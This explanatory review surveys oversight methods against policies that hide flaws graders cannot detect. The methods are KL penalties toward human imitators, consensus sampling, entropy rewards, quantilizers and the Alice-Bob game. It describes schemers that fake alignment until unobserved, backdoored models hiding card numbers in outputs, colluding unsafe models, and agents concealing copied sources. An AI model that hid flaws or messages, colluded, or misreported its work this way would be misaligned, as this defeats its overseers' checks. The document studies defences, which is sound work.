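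Tuning does not seem to solve this. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared several rewards for confidence or self-agreement, and all eventually led to collapse, whatever the settings. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy per token led to repetition. A bonus for exploration can help if it comes early enough. In one set-up in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small model answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and a bonus large enough to prevent collapse was sometimes too small to reverse it.

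So a trainer who wants a narrow range of outputs needs a standard from outside the policy to say which outputs belong in it.

### Staying close to how a person would continue

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed such a standard in a May 2025 online discussion of a game meant to make policies choose at random among acceptable outputs. He preferred to reward a policy for doing well on measures that correlate with harmlessness and that narrow the range of solutions when maximised. His favoured measure was how close the output is to how a human would continue the work.

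The trainer stops the policy partway through an output and asks a person to continue it as effectively and safely as they can. A second model learns to imitate these continuations, and a KL penalty keeps the policy close to this imitator. Like any KL penalty, it preserves the reference model's proportions among outputs the grader cannot tell apart, and here those are roughly the proportions people would produce. For example, if one in fifty patches written by people is flawed, the same is true of patches written by the ideal policy.

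A limit on the divergence works much better against elaborate schemes than against common mistakes. Let ε be the probability that the imitator produces an output in some harmful set and q the probability that the policy does. If the policy's KL divergence from the imitator is D bits, then

D ≥ q log₂(q/ε) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − ε)) ≥ q log₂(1/ε) − 1.

The first step holds because the divergence between two whole distributions is at least the divergence between their chances of any one event. The second holds because the entropy of a yes-or-no event is at most one bit. It follows that

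q ≤ (D + 1)/log₂(1/ε).

Suppose D is 10 bits. If the imitator has one chance in 10²⁰ of writing something that decodes to a given card number, the policy can do so at most about one time in six. But the formula gives no useful limit for a flaw that people introduce 2% of the time, because making that flaw certain takes only 5.6 bits.

Trainers have held policies to a divergence budget before. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work to train language models on human feedback set a target divergence and adjusted the penalty's strength to stay near it. Divergence is usually measured from the starting model, which Greenblatt considered a poor reference because it might be misaligned, or else much less capable than a person.

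Collecting human answers is not enough to build a trustworthy imitator. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, a write-up of Greenblatt's ideas, considers an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims. It might imitate people faithfully in training, where people wrote every answer. In use, it would continue its own text, which would contain small mistakes that no person would make. It could recognise these mistakes, conclude that nobody was going to correct it, and behave badly from then on.

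The remedy is to have people continue text that the AI began. In the version meant for practical use, the trainer cuts AI answers into chunks too short for the AI to be confident who wrote them, and a person writes the next chunk after each cut. The write-up suggests chunks of about 200 words, with a rough guess that the labour would cost less than ten times as much as complete human answers. The chunks may need to be much shorter if the imitator is used to restrain a policy trained on rewards, because that policy's text is easier to recognise as non-human.

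The designers of the randomising game at first mistook Greenblatt's proposal for an ordinary penalty on word choice. After reading the details, they worried instead that the method is limited by human skill and needs a continuing supply of human samples. They wanted a safeguard for AI systems doing advanced research, and did not want to assume that human skill or the supply of samples would be good enough for that. They could imagine preferring Greenblatt's method if they had cheap access to sufficiently capable people. They also wondered how long it would take to train a policy out of bad initial behaviour, such as a first solution that loads an insecure software package in its opening lines.

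Results in chess and Go suggest that the skill limit is not absolute. *Modeling Strong and Human-like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* tested programs that searched for good moves but were penalized for departing from a model trained to imitate human play. They played better than the imitation model alone and predicted strong players' moves more accurately. However, the search had a reliable measure of success because games have a clear winner, and hidden flaws matter most in tasks that lack such a measure.

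A more basic difficulty is that the policy stays close to the imitator, which is only an estimate of the person. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that a careful imitator in an unfamiliar situation must allow for actions the person would almost never take, because it has too little data to rule them out. A policy trained for reward can find those actions while diverging little from the imitator. Their theoretical alternative is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. Their argument concerns optimising against an imitator. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Cohen and Hutter, considers imitators on their own and argues that even advanced ones would probably not cause human extinction.

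A KL penalty can also fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that overestimates become rare too slowly as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that a policy can then earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model. The reward models tested in the paper did not seem to have such errors, and a test suite that awards at most 1 point cannot have them.

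### Trusting only what several models would produce

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses agreement among several models in place of a human standard. If two models independently produce exactly the same output, using it is reasonable even if one of them is malicious, because the other would have produced it too. Long outputs almost never match exactly, so the method instead compares the probabilities that the models assign to an output.

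The user has k models and assumes that s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm then runs for up to R rounds. In each round, it

- picks a model at random and samples an output y from it;
- computes the probability that each of the k models gives to y;
- accepts y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.

If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

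Suppose there are three models, two of them safe. The algorithm sets an output's acceptance rate by dividing the average of its two smallest probabilities by the average of all three. If the models give an output probabilities of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, those averages are 0.009 and 0.010, so the algorithm accepts it 90% of the time. If one model gives an output a probability of 0.6 and the others give it one in a million each, the acceptance rate is about 1 in 200,000. The second output is suspicious because only one model was at all likely to write it, so the algorithm can reject it without anyone finding anything wrong with it.

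The risk bound follows from one cancellation. The chance of sampling y in a given round is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance rate leaves g(y), the average of the s smallest. Now take any set of harmful outputs, and let ε be the safe models' average probability of producing one. The s smallest probabilities for an output never add up to more than those of the safe models, so the sum of g over the harmful set is at most ε. Over R rounds,

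risk ≤ R · ε,

whatever the other models do. If the safe models do some kind of harm one time in a million, ten rounds raise the limit to one in 100,000. The proof works for every harmful set at once, so the user does not have to define harm or recognise it.

The bound is much less useful for ordinary flaws. If even the safe models write a flawed patch 2% of the time, the bound for ten rounds is up to 20%. Agreement also doesn't protect against a weakness that all the models share. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against "universal" jailbreak prompts, which get past the safeguards of many models. To defeat the method with a backdoor, an attacker would have to plant it in more than k − s models.

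### Limits on hidden messages and on abstention

Consensus sampling also limits how much information an unsafe model can pass on. Kalai and colleagues show that it gives the same results as a procedure that draws R outputs from the safe models alone. The unsafe models then influence only which of the R outputs is returned, or whether the procedure abstains. That is a choice among R + 1 options, so it carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits, even if the task has 10²⁰ acceptable answers.

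With 15 rounds, the limit is 4 bits per answer. It applies to each prompt separately, so an unsafe model could in principle still leak a 67-bit card number across 17 answers.

How often the algorithm abstains depends on how similar the safe models are. Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all outputs, which is the chance of accepting something in one round. The chance of abstaining is then (1 − Z)^R. The *overlap* of two models is

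Σ min(p₁(y), p₂(y)),

which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output. With three models, two of them safe, Z is at least half the safe pair's overlap. An overlap of 0.2 therefore gives an abstention rate of at most 0.9^R, which is 35% after 10 rounds, 12% after 20 and 0.5% after 50.

In this case, the extra rounds add little risk. At most a fraction ε/Z of accepted outputs are harmful, and since Z is at least 0.1, the risk never exceeds ten times that of the safe models, however many rounds there are.

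### Two small experiments

Kalai and colleagues first tested the algorithm on strings of 64 bits. One safe source chose every bit at random, and the other produced 1s 52% of the time. A third source hid a secret of 1 to 16 bits in its strings. They ran 20,000 trials for each combination of secret length and number of rounds, from one round to five. The algorithm suppressed longer secrets more strongly, and it abstained less often with more rounds.

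Under the acceptance rule, if the slight bias is ignored, about 67% of accepted strings contain a one-bit secret, the same share as when picking a source at random. A safe source matches a single bit half the time by chance, so there is little to detect. With a 16-bit secret, the share falls to about 1 in 33,000, compared with a third when picking a source at random.

The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an image-generation model, with 30 prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two sources were ordinary copies of the model. The third source hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in pictures that looked normal, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them. Picking a source at random would return a picture with the hidden number a third of the time.

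| Rounds | Abstention expected from the formula | Abstention observed | Pictures returned with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37% | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 23% | 0 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10% | 0 |
| 4 | 6% | 0% | 0 |

With only 30 prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could still be as high as 12%. The test, which Kalai and colleagues call a sanity check, was also easy. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the unsafe source gave zero probability to every picture except its own.

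### Why long text is difficult

Independently trained models may overlap very little on long answers, because small differences in habit accumulate. Suppose one model picks between two equally good wordings 50–50 and another picks 60–40. For a single choice, their overlap is 0.9. For n independent choices of this kind, the overlap cannot exceed

(√(0.5 · 0.6) + √(0.5 · 0.4))ⁿ ≈ 0.995ⁿ,

which is 60% for 100 choices, 0.6% for 1,000 and 0.004% for 2,000. In the last case, if the third model does not cooperate, the algorithm needs more than 50,000 rounds on average to accept anything. The limits on risk and hidden information then become very loose.

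Real models may do somewhat better, because a model that starts with one convention tends to keep to it. But Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found little overlap even between models trained the same way.

Two models' outputs can overlap heavily when answers are short and constrained. If one model answers "yes" to a question 95% of the time and another 90% of the time, they overlap by 95%. Chemical formulas and factual identifications may also overlap a lot. So the method works best on tasks that already give a policy few choices, and worst on the long patches that most need protection.

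Kalai and colleagues suggest ways to increase overlap. A small model that nobody suspects of planting hidden harm could write the answer, with more capable models supplying short hints or checking the result. Developers could also train models to stay close to the small one. Alternatively, the algorithm could accept outputs up to 2^L times as readily. This makes it abstain less often, but multiplies the risk limit by 2^L and lets through up to L more bits.

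Consensus sampling filters finished outputs and does not train a policy. It also needs the exact probability that each model assigns to each output. To get a similar effect during training, one could reward a policy for writing outputs to which other models assign high probability, which amounts to a KL penalty with those models in place of the human imitator. This would again depend on the reference models being safe.

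### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) introduces Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It keeps the rejected candidates, and if all R rounds fail, it shortlists those that came closest to acceptance. For each of these, it adds up only the highest probabilities the models gave it, then returns the candidate with the largest total. This is meant to stop unsafe models from blocking good answers by giving them very low probabilities.

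The experiments used the output probabilities of small Qwen models to simulate safe models, and distorted those probabilities to simulate unsafe ones. An answer counted as safe if a safe model had produced it. The last column gives the remaining answers, which came from unsafe models.

| Situation | Method | Safe | Abstained | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority | Original | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
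| Safe majority | Reliable | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Unsafe models collude | Original | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The new method gives about four times as many safe answers when most models are safe, but it also more than doubles the unsafe ones. If a safe answer is worth 1 and abstaining leads to a fallback worth 0.3, the original method is better if an unsafe answer does more than about 4.4 points of harm. With the values from the patch example, where a flawed patch is worth −9, both methods do worse than always using the fallback.

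The theoretical guarantee also weakens when the models overlap too little, because the limit on risk gains an extra term: the chance that all R rounds fail multiplied by the risk of the answer chosen afterwards. This term is negligible if the models overlap enough that at least one round almost always succeeds. In these simulations, the original method abstained in most cases, so the answer would often come from the final step, after every round had failed.

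### The cost to unusual good answers

Consensus sampling rejects an output that only one model would produce, whether it is brilliant or malicious. Kalai and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since a "lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one". Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that they say had seemed the most elegant design available. The US standards agency adopted it, and it turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency.

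A KL penalty is more forgiving, because an unusual output can earn its place through a higher reward. Suppose the human imitator gives an ordinary solution a probability of 10% and an unusual one a probability of one in a million. The ideal policy produces both equally often if the unusual one scores higher by

β · ln(100,000) ≈ 11.5β.

At β = 0.1, an advantage of 1.15 points is enough. If the grader cannot tell the two apart, the unusual solution gets no advantage and stays rare. So the penalty allows originality when the grader can see its benefit, but discourages it when the grader cannot see whether it helps or harms. This also discourages valuable work that nobody can yet judge, such as an odd research idea that would have proved useful years later.

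Users may not miss variety in routine patches, but uniformity changes how failures are distributed. Suppose a policy fixes 1,000 similar defects, and each way of fixing them has a 2% chance of being flawed. If the policy uses a different fix each time, about 20 patches will be flawed. If it uses the same fix throughout, there is a 98% chance that none will be flawed and a 2% chance that all 1,000 will be. The expected number of flawed patches is the same, but an attacker who found a flaw in the shared fix could exploit every patch. However, an expert could clear or reject all the patches by examining one fix, as long as the programs around it were similar enough.

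## Should the policy choose at random among outputs that score the same?

One way to limit a policy's choice is to accept only a few outputs. Another is to keep all the alternatives but require the policy to pick at random among outputs with the same score. A flawed patch then appears only as often as it would by chance, even if the policy has a reason to prefer it.

### Rewarding randomness

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this answer to the informed oversight problem in *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective*. When many outputs share the top score, a policy may settle on any of them, including a bad one. Taylor therefore scores the policy's whole distribution over outputs, d, instead of single outputs:

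J(d) = E_d[f(y)] − λ · KL(d‖p).

Here f is the grader's score, p a base distribution that the trainer chooses, and λ the strength of the penalty. Let d\*(y) = p(y) · exp(f(y)/λ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. As Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows, the objective then becomes

J(d) = λ log Z − λ · KL(d‖d\*).

The last term is zero only if d = d\*, so there is exactly one best distribution. Without the penalty, every mixture of top-scoring outputs would be equally good.

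This is the objective of ordinary training with a KL penalty, and d\* is the ideal policy from the first section. What matters is the choice of p. If p is not the starting model but gives every output the same probability, the penalty turns into a plain reward for entropy. This follows from an identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025),

−KL(d‖p) = H(d) + Σ d(y) log p(y),

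where H(d) is the entropy. With a uniform p, the sum is a constant.

Taylor was unsure whether λ could be low enough to encourage good scores and still high enough to single out one distribution. For graders that only pass or fail an output, Dymetman gives a formula. If a share A of the base distribution's outputs pass, the ideal policy passes with probability μ when

1/λ = ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + ln((1 − A)/A).

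Going from 10% to 99% takes a λ of about 0.15, which is not especially small.

Taylor also worried that a policy could come close to the best value of J and still be bad. Suppose 1% of passing patches are flawed under d\*, and the policy raises this to 10%. The average value of a passing patch falls from 0.9 to 0, but at λ = 0.15 the policy loses only about 0.02 points of J. Training would have to be very precise to correct such a small loss.

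Training often falls well short of the ideal distribution. Dymetman shows this with a toy policy that writes three symbols, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last symbols match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it cannot reliably match the first and last symbols while varying the middle one. With 1/λ = 5, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 combined. With 1/λ = 10, it put 97% on 000 alone. Large networks are far more flexible, but Dymetman argues that memorising one passing output is still much easier for them than balancing all of them.

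Sinha and colleagues propose a different correction, which divides each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it. This is meant to make the policy produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards, without relying on a KL penalty to prevent collapse. Like Taylor's method, it requires knowing how probable each outcome was.

### Measuring the policy's randomness

Christiano replied to Taylor that estimating those probabilities was the most fundamental difficulty. A trainer might train a second model to estimate how likely the policy is to produce each output, then give a bonus for unlikely ones. But if this model cannot distinguish good outputs from bad ones, it gives both the same estimate, even when the policy produces only bad ones. In the Arbital example with forbidden strings, a policy that always writes a forbidden string would appear to be writing random noise and would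 receive the full bonus.

Taylor suggested having the policy write one bit at a time and state the probability of each. Language models similarly assign a probability to every token before sampling it, so the trainer can multiply these to get the exact probability of a text. This removes the need for a second model, but high entropy still doesn't show that the policy varies the part that matters. Suppose a patch has 50 places where either of two variable names would do, plus one choice between a sound check and a flawed one. A fully random policy has 51 bits of entropy, while one that picks the names at random but always writes the flawed check still has 50.

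The randomness of a policy's answers is also harder to measure when the model reasons before it answers. The trainer knows the probability of the reasoning and the answer together, but many chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer. A policy could reason differently every time, always submit the same patch, and still show high entropy. Christiano raised a general version of this problem, in which the leftovers of a computation inflate its measured randomness. Taylor suggested penalizing the policy for leftover bits, but agreed that this would not work for one-way functions. If a policy picks a random x and outputs O(x), where O is a one-way function, x is a leftover that adds no randomness to the output, but no feasible method can recover x from the output to cancel it.

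### When bad outputs outnumber good ones

Christiano also doubted that the ideal distribution would solve the problem. There could be far more bad plans than good ones, because a good plan may have to get every step right, while a plan with a subtle bug in one step may leave the other steps free to vary. Taylor agreed that a trainer would also have to set up the problem so that the resulting distribution is desirable.

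Suppose an indistinguishable set contains 1,010 patches, and the policy picks each with equal probability. The table gives the average value of its patches, using +1 for a sound patch and −9 for a flawed one:

| Policy | 1,000 sound, 10 flawed | 10 sound, 1,000 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks a flawed patch | −9 | −9 |
| Picks at random | 0.90 | −8.90 |
| Always picks a sound patch | 1 | 1 |

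In the first case, randomness prevents nearly all the harm that a malicious policy could do, and a well-behaved one loses only 0.1 points. In the second, randomness barely restrains the malicious policy and makes the well-behaved one almost as harmful.

The counts also depend on what the trainer treats as a separate output. Suppose a defect has one sound fix that can be written only one way, and one flawed fix with 20 variables that could each have either of two names. There is one sound patch and about a million flawed ones if the trainer counts each distinct text, but one of each if it counts ideas. A base distribution that reflects how people write avoids some of this arbitrariness, since people don't write a fix a million times as often because its variables could have other names.

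Rad and colleagues find a similar trade-off when they add a KL penalty to their model of graders with random errors. The share of bad outputs then settles between none and all, at a level that depends on the reference model. So the penalty prevents bad outputs from taking over completely, but it also prevents training with a good grader from eliminating them.

### Quantilizers

Taylor's 2016 paper on *quantilizers* offers a guarantee that doesn't require counting bad outputs. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D, such as the actions a person might take, and ranks the outputs by score. It then samples from the top share q, keeping the proportions of D. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the main property, which is that a quantilizer's probability of choosing y satisfies

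Q(y) ≤ D(y)/q.

Adding this up over any set of harmful outputs gives

chance of harm under Q ≤ (chance of harm under D)/q.

Sampling from the top 1% therefore raises the chance of any kind of harm at most a hundredfold, even if the trainer doesn't know what the harm is. If people following D would do some kind of harm one time in a million, the quantilizer does it at most one time in 10,000.

The limit applies to one choice at a time, so a chance of one in 10,000 per task adds up to almost 10% over 1,000 independent tasks. According to MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of Taylor's work, quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and their safety depends strongly on the choice of D.

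Quantilizers also have a weakness when outputs tie. Suppose 10% of the patches under D pass every check, and 2% of those (0.2% of all patches) are flawed. With q = 10%, the quantilizer samples from exactly the passing patches, so 2% of its output is flawed and the average value is 0.8. With q = 1%, it has to pick a tenth of the passing patches, even though they all have the same score. The definition allows any order among ties, so all the flawed patches could rank first. They would then make up 20% of the output, and the average value would be −1. The trainer can prevent this by breaking ties at random or by never setting q below the share of outputs that pass.

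If the score differs from the true value only because of unseen harms, and those harms average at most k under D, a quantilizer's true value is at least its average score minus k/q. Carey describes Taylor's proof that no other strategy using only outputs from D has a better guarantee. The guarantee fails if some outputs also have unlimited unseen benefits, because large benefits can then offset large harms in the average. In that case, only imitating D gives a guarantee.

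Carey tested approximate quantilizers, which learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations, on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In all three, ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the score and the quantilizers did better. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in a task where a simulated robot hops forward, and only when they learned from the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and a pinball game, although the pinball game was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

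### Random choice among high-scoring states

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study an agent that visits every state of its environment, picks at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. Suppose a share ε of the states have false rewards, and good states are plentiful enough that at most half have a true reward below 0.5, at most a tenth below 0.1, and so on. With the best threshold, the agent loses at most

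1 − (1 − √ε)²

per step compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. With ε = 0.1%, this is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary agent can lose nearly everything under the same conditions, because the single best-looking state may be a false one.

In a small grid world, one tile appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing, while one, two or four good tiles were each worth 0.9. The last column shows the expected result if the agent picked a tile at random from the good ones and the false one, with equal probability, and stayed there.

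| Good tiles | Ordinary agent's true reward | Randomising agent's true reward | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

These are results for the lowest of three thresholds. With one good tile, the higher thresholds gave only 0.13 and 0.05.

The agent must also randomise over states rather than actions. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 others lead to the same false one. Picking an action at random leads to the false state 99% of the time, while picking a state at random does so half the time. Everitt and colleagues therefore have their more general agent choose among policies that get their reward from different states. For patches, this would mean choosing between different ways to fix a defect, but a grader that cannot detect a flaw may also be unable to tell which differences matter.

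Everitt and colleagues add that choosing at random would not help if false rewards were scattered at random. It helps when false rewards coincide with what the agent prefers, as they do when the agent seeks them out. So random choice, like a narrow range of outputs, does not help against honest mistakes.

### Harm that builds up across tasks

Some choices are harmless individually but harmful in combination. Suppose a coding agent sets up 20 services and must leave one of ten maintenance ports open on each. Any port is safe by itself, but an attacker who finds the same port open on all 20 can take over the whole system. A grader that checks one service at a time should give every port the same reward, so changing that reward would not help. A policy that acts to help the attacker, or that merely has a fixed default, opens the same port every time. If the policy instead picks each port uniformly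 at random, the chance that all 20 match is one in 10¹⁹.

*Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) calls this the *exploitable search problem*. It arises on tasks with many correct solutions, where a misaligned AI can pursue an aim across many answers without lowering its reward on any of them. The proposal concerns tasks where no single failure would be catastrophic. Its main example is an AI that gives sound advice about which experiments to run but systematically avoids mentioning problems the researchers have overlooked.

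Greenblatt thought that example was ordinary underperformance, because a grader comparing two pieces of advice would prefer the one that mentioned the problem, provided the grader could recognise the problem once it was mentioned. For Greenblatt, the central case was an output that does well on everything people can check but also contains something extremely subtle, such as a security hole. Pfau and Irving's side replied that comparison would still fail if the AI could easily find a harmful answer but nobody could easily explain the harm, or if the harm came from many steps that no single reviewer saw together.

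In theory, rewarding entropy would solve the problem, because a policy that samples outputs purely by their rewards cannot also choose them to serve another aim. Pfau and Irving expect that the exact solution cannot be reached in most cases. They add that a policy short of that solution can gain entropy by varying details such as variable names.

A standard technique from theoretical computer science fails too. The trainer could pick a random *hash function*, which turns each output into a string of k bits, and accept only outputs whose string is all zeros. Each extra bit rules out about half the remaining outputs, so enough bits would leave the policy no choice, but finding an acceptable output takes about 2ᵏ attempts. Twenty bits require about a million attempts, and a long program may need thousands of bits because its spacing, comments and names can vary so much. A short hash would not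 help, because the policy could keep its flaw and change the spacing until the hash was all zeros.

### A game between Alice and Bob

Pfau and Irving propose a game that rewards only the kinds of variety that matter. Alice is the policy in training and Bob is an opposing model. For each task:

1. Bob secretly chooses a classifier that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice writes an output.
3. If the classifier does not label it evil, Alice wins.
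4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can write an output that scores about as well and is not evil by the same classifier. Otherwise Alice wins.

Bob's labels need not reflect real harm. Suppose four patches pass every check, and Alice writes the first 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. Bob can label every patch except the second as evil, and Alice then wins only 10% of the time. If Alice picks evenly, she wins 25% of the time whichever patch Bob allows. Bob has to pick evenly too, or Alice could favour the patch he allows most often. So with unlimited computing power and a pass-or-fail reward, in the only equilibrium Alice chooses uniformly among all passing outputs.

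Pfau and Irving then assume that every bad output has a good one near it with a similar score, such as the same patch with its flaw removed. They conclude that at least half of Alice's outputs are good. This follows only if each bad output is matched with a different good one. If 100 flawed patches are all versions of the same sound patch, a uniform choice among the 101 is flawed 99% of the time. Christiano's objection about density therefore applies to the game too.

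With unlimited computing power, the game has the same result as rewarding entropy. Pfau and Irving hope it will do better when computing power is limited, because they can restrict Bob's choices. In one version, Bob writes a short prompt, and an output counts as evil if a base model finds it less likely with the prompt than without it. If the prompt tells Alice to build on a certain paper, she loses if she ignores that paper. Alice has to vary her ideas, but she gains nothing from arbitrary changes to variable names, because no short prompt describes them. This could make training exponentially faster than rewarding the entropy of every token. The method works only if short prompts can pick out every kind of harmful output, and Alice and Bob might collude if they share a harmful aim.

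### Would a well-behaved policy become harmful?

Greenblatt objected that the game could corrupt a policy that was behaving well. Suppose Bob's classifiers detect harm. If Alice always writes harmless outputs, she beats them all, so Bob does better by reversing some of them to label harmless outputs as evil. Alice can beat the reversed classifiers only with harmful outputs. In equilibrium, she writes harmful outputs about half the time, even if she would otherwise have written none. Greenblatt saw no way to reduce this to almost never, and said the proposal "feels sunk".

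The reply was that harmless outputs probably make up nearly all the high-scoring ones, so a policy that is always harmless is already close to the ideal of choosing at random. Greenblatt answered that this argument relied on choosing evenly among all outputs, which Pfau and Irving had wanted to avoid by restricting the classifiers.

A longer reply pointed out that few of Bob's prompts would concern safety. Against a well-behaved Alice, Bob would mostly pick prompts about methods or structure that she rarely used. Suppose he has 100 prompts, only one calls for a harmful output, and no output satisfies more than one prompt. Alice then has to satisfy each equally often, so 1% of her outputs are harmful. If he has only two prompts, one for harmless outputs and one for harmful ones, 50% are harmful, as Greenblatt feared. The result again depends on the share of options that are harmful, but here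 the options are Bob's prompts instead of finished texts.

How much harm is acceptable depends on the purpose. Pfau and Irving's side distinguished three goals: making Alice cover most reasonable ideas, stopping her from serving the same hidden aim across many tasks, and making harmful outputs rare overall. They thought the game could achieve the first two, but doubted it could achieve the third for hidden security holes in code. If an attack needs 20 outputs that all serve one aim, and each independently does so half the time, the attack succeeds about once in a million attempts. But if a single flawed patch is worth −9, choosing it half the time gives an average of −4, far below the fallback.

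In the same discussion, Pfau and Irving's side accepted that the method would probably need some information about which outputs are dangerous. Greenblatt preferred keeping the policy close to human work, which would provide that information.

### Untested methods and imperfect randomness

No experiment on the game appears to have been published. Pfau and Irving's side described a test that would make them fairly confident in the game if it passed. Researchers would first train a model to imitate code with security holes, then train it on the game. The game would pass if the rate of security holes returned to its original level in a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of bad examples. They also suggested comparing the game with rewards for entropy to see which better stops a model from coordinating its answers across tasks.

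There is evidence on whether language models can choose at random when a game calls for it. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that training a model to be a helpful assistant tended to make it more predictable, and easier for a fixed opponent to beat. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested newer models on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. A player can avoid exploitation only by being unpredictable. The table shows how much an opponent gained by learning a model's habits, as a percentage of what the opponent would earn if both sides played perfectly:

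| Model | On its own | With access to a randomiser |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% |

Models can randomise fairly well in a simple game when they have a source of random numbers and a reason to use it. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, however, the gain with a randomiser was too small to distinguish from zero.

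A policy with a hidden aim might not choose at random, so the trainer would have to do it. For example, the trainer could ask for ten passing patches and pick one at random. But the policy still writes the patches, and it can put the same flaw in all ten.

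## When is it worth paying for a better check?

Lowering the reward, abstaining and randomising all leave sound patches mixed with flawed ones that the grader cannot tell apart from them. A better check separates at least some of them, so the trainer can reward them differently. It also takes expert time or computing power, which the trainer can weigh against the check's benefit.

### What a check is worth

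Suppose 5% of passing patches are flawed. Accepting all of them is worth 1 − 10 · 0.05 = 0.5 per patch. With a perfect check, the trainer would keep the sound patches and replace the flawed ones with the fallback, which is worth

0.95 · 1 + 0.05 · 0.3 = 0.965.

The check is therefore worth up to 0.465 points per patch. If 20% of patches are flawed, the best rule without a check is to use the fallback every time, which earns 0.3 points per patch. A perfect check raises this to 0.86, so a check is worth up to 0.56 points per patch.

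A perfect check is worth 9.3p to a trainer who would otherwise accept every passing patch, because it lets the trainer reject the flawed ones, and 0.7(1 − p) to a trainer who would otherwise always use the fallback, because it lets the trainer accept the sound ones. The check is worth most at the break-even share of 7%, where the two amounts are equal. The last column below is for a check that misses a quarter of the flawed patches but never rejects a sound one.

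| Share of flawed patches | Best value without a check | Worth of a perfect check | Worth of a check that misses a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 7% | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0 |

The imperfect check loses most of its value when flaws are common. When 20% of patches are flawed, about 6% of those the check lets through are still flawed, so accepting them is only slightly better than using the fallback. Above about 23%, the trainer would use the fallback whatever the check found, so the check is not worth buying.

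These figures cover only the patches that the trainer checks. A check used in training can be worth far more, because it also changes what the policy writes later. If checking 10,000 patches in training lowered the flawed share from 5% to 1%, each later patch would gain 0.4 points on average, or 40 points per check over a million later patches. But the policy may instead learn to fool the check, as policies did with the cheating monitors described earlier, so the trainer needs a separate audit to tell which has happened.

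### Paying the policy to explain itself

The policy often knows something about its output that the grader does not, and asking is cheap. Christiano considered rewarding an agent for the overseer's score plus a measure of how informative its explanation is:

total reward = score + w · information,

where w is the weight on information. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that the two parts conflict when an honest explanation would lower the score. Take the agent that has to write an original analysis and may copy one from the library, with invented numbers:

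| What the agent does | Score | Information | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes its own analysis | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Copies and hides the source | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Copies and names the source | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

If the weight w is small, an agent loses more reward than it gains by naming its source, so it does better to omit it. Raising w enough to fix this can favor derivative work, because an agent that has copied has more to reveal. No value of w makes original work the best option here, since it beats hidden copying only if w is above 1.5 and admitted copying only if w is below 1.25.

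Saunders's fix lets the overseer learn over time. The overseer scores each action before reading its explanation, but uses what it learned from all earlier explanations. The agent earns the information reward only if the overseer learns something new from the explanation. An agent with an undetected trick therefore does best by using it and explaining it, which earns a high reward for both the action and the explanation. If the agent repeats the trick, the overseer recognises it and learns nothing new, so both rewards are low. Each action is a separate episode, so the agent gains nothing by saving a trick for later.

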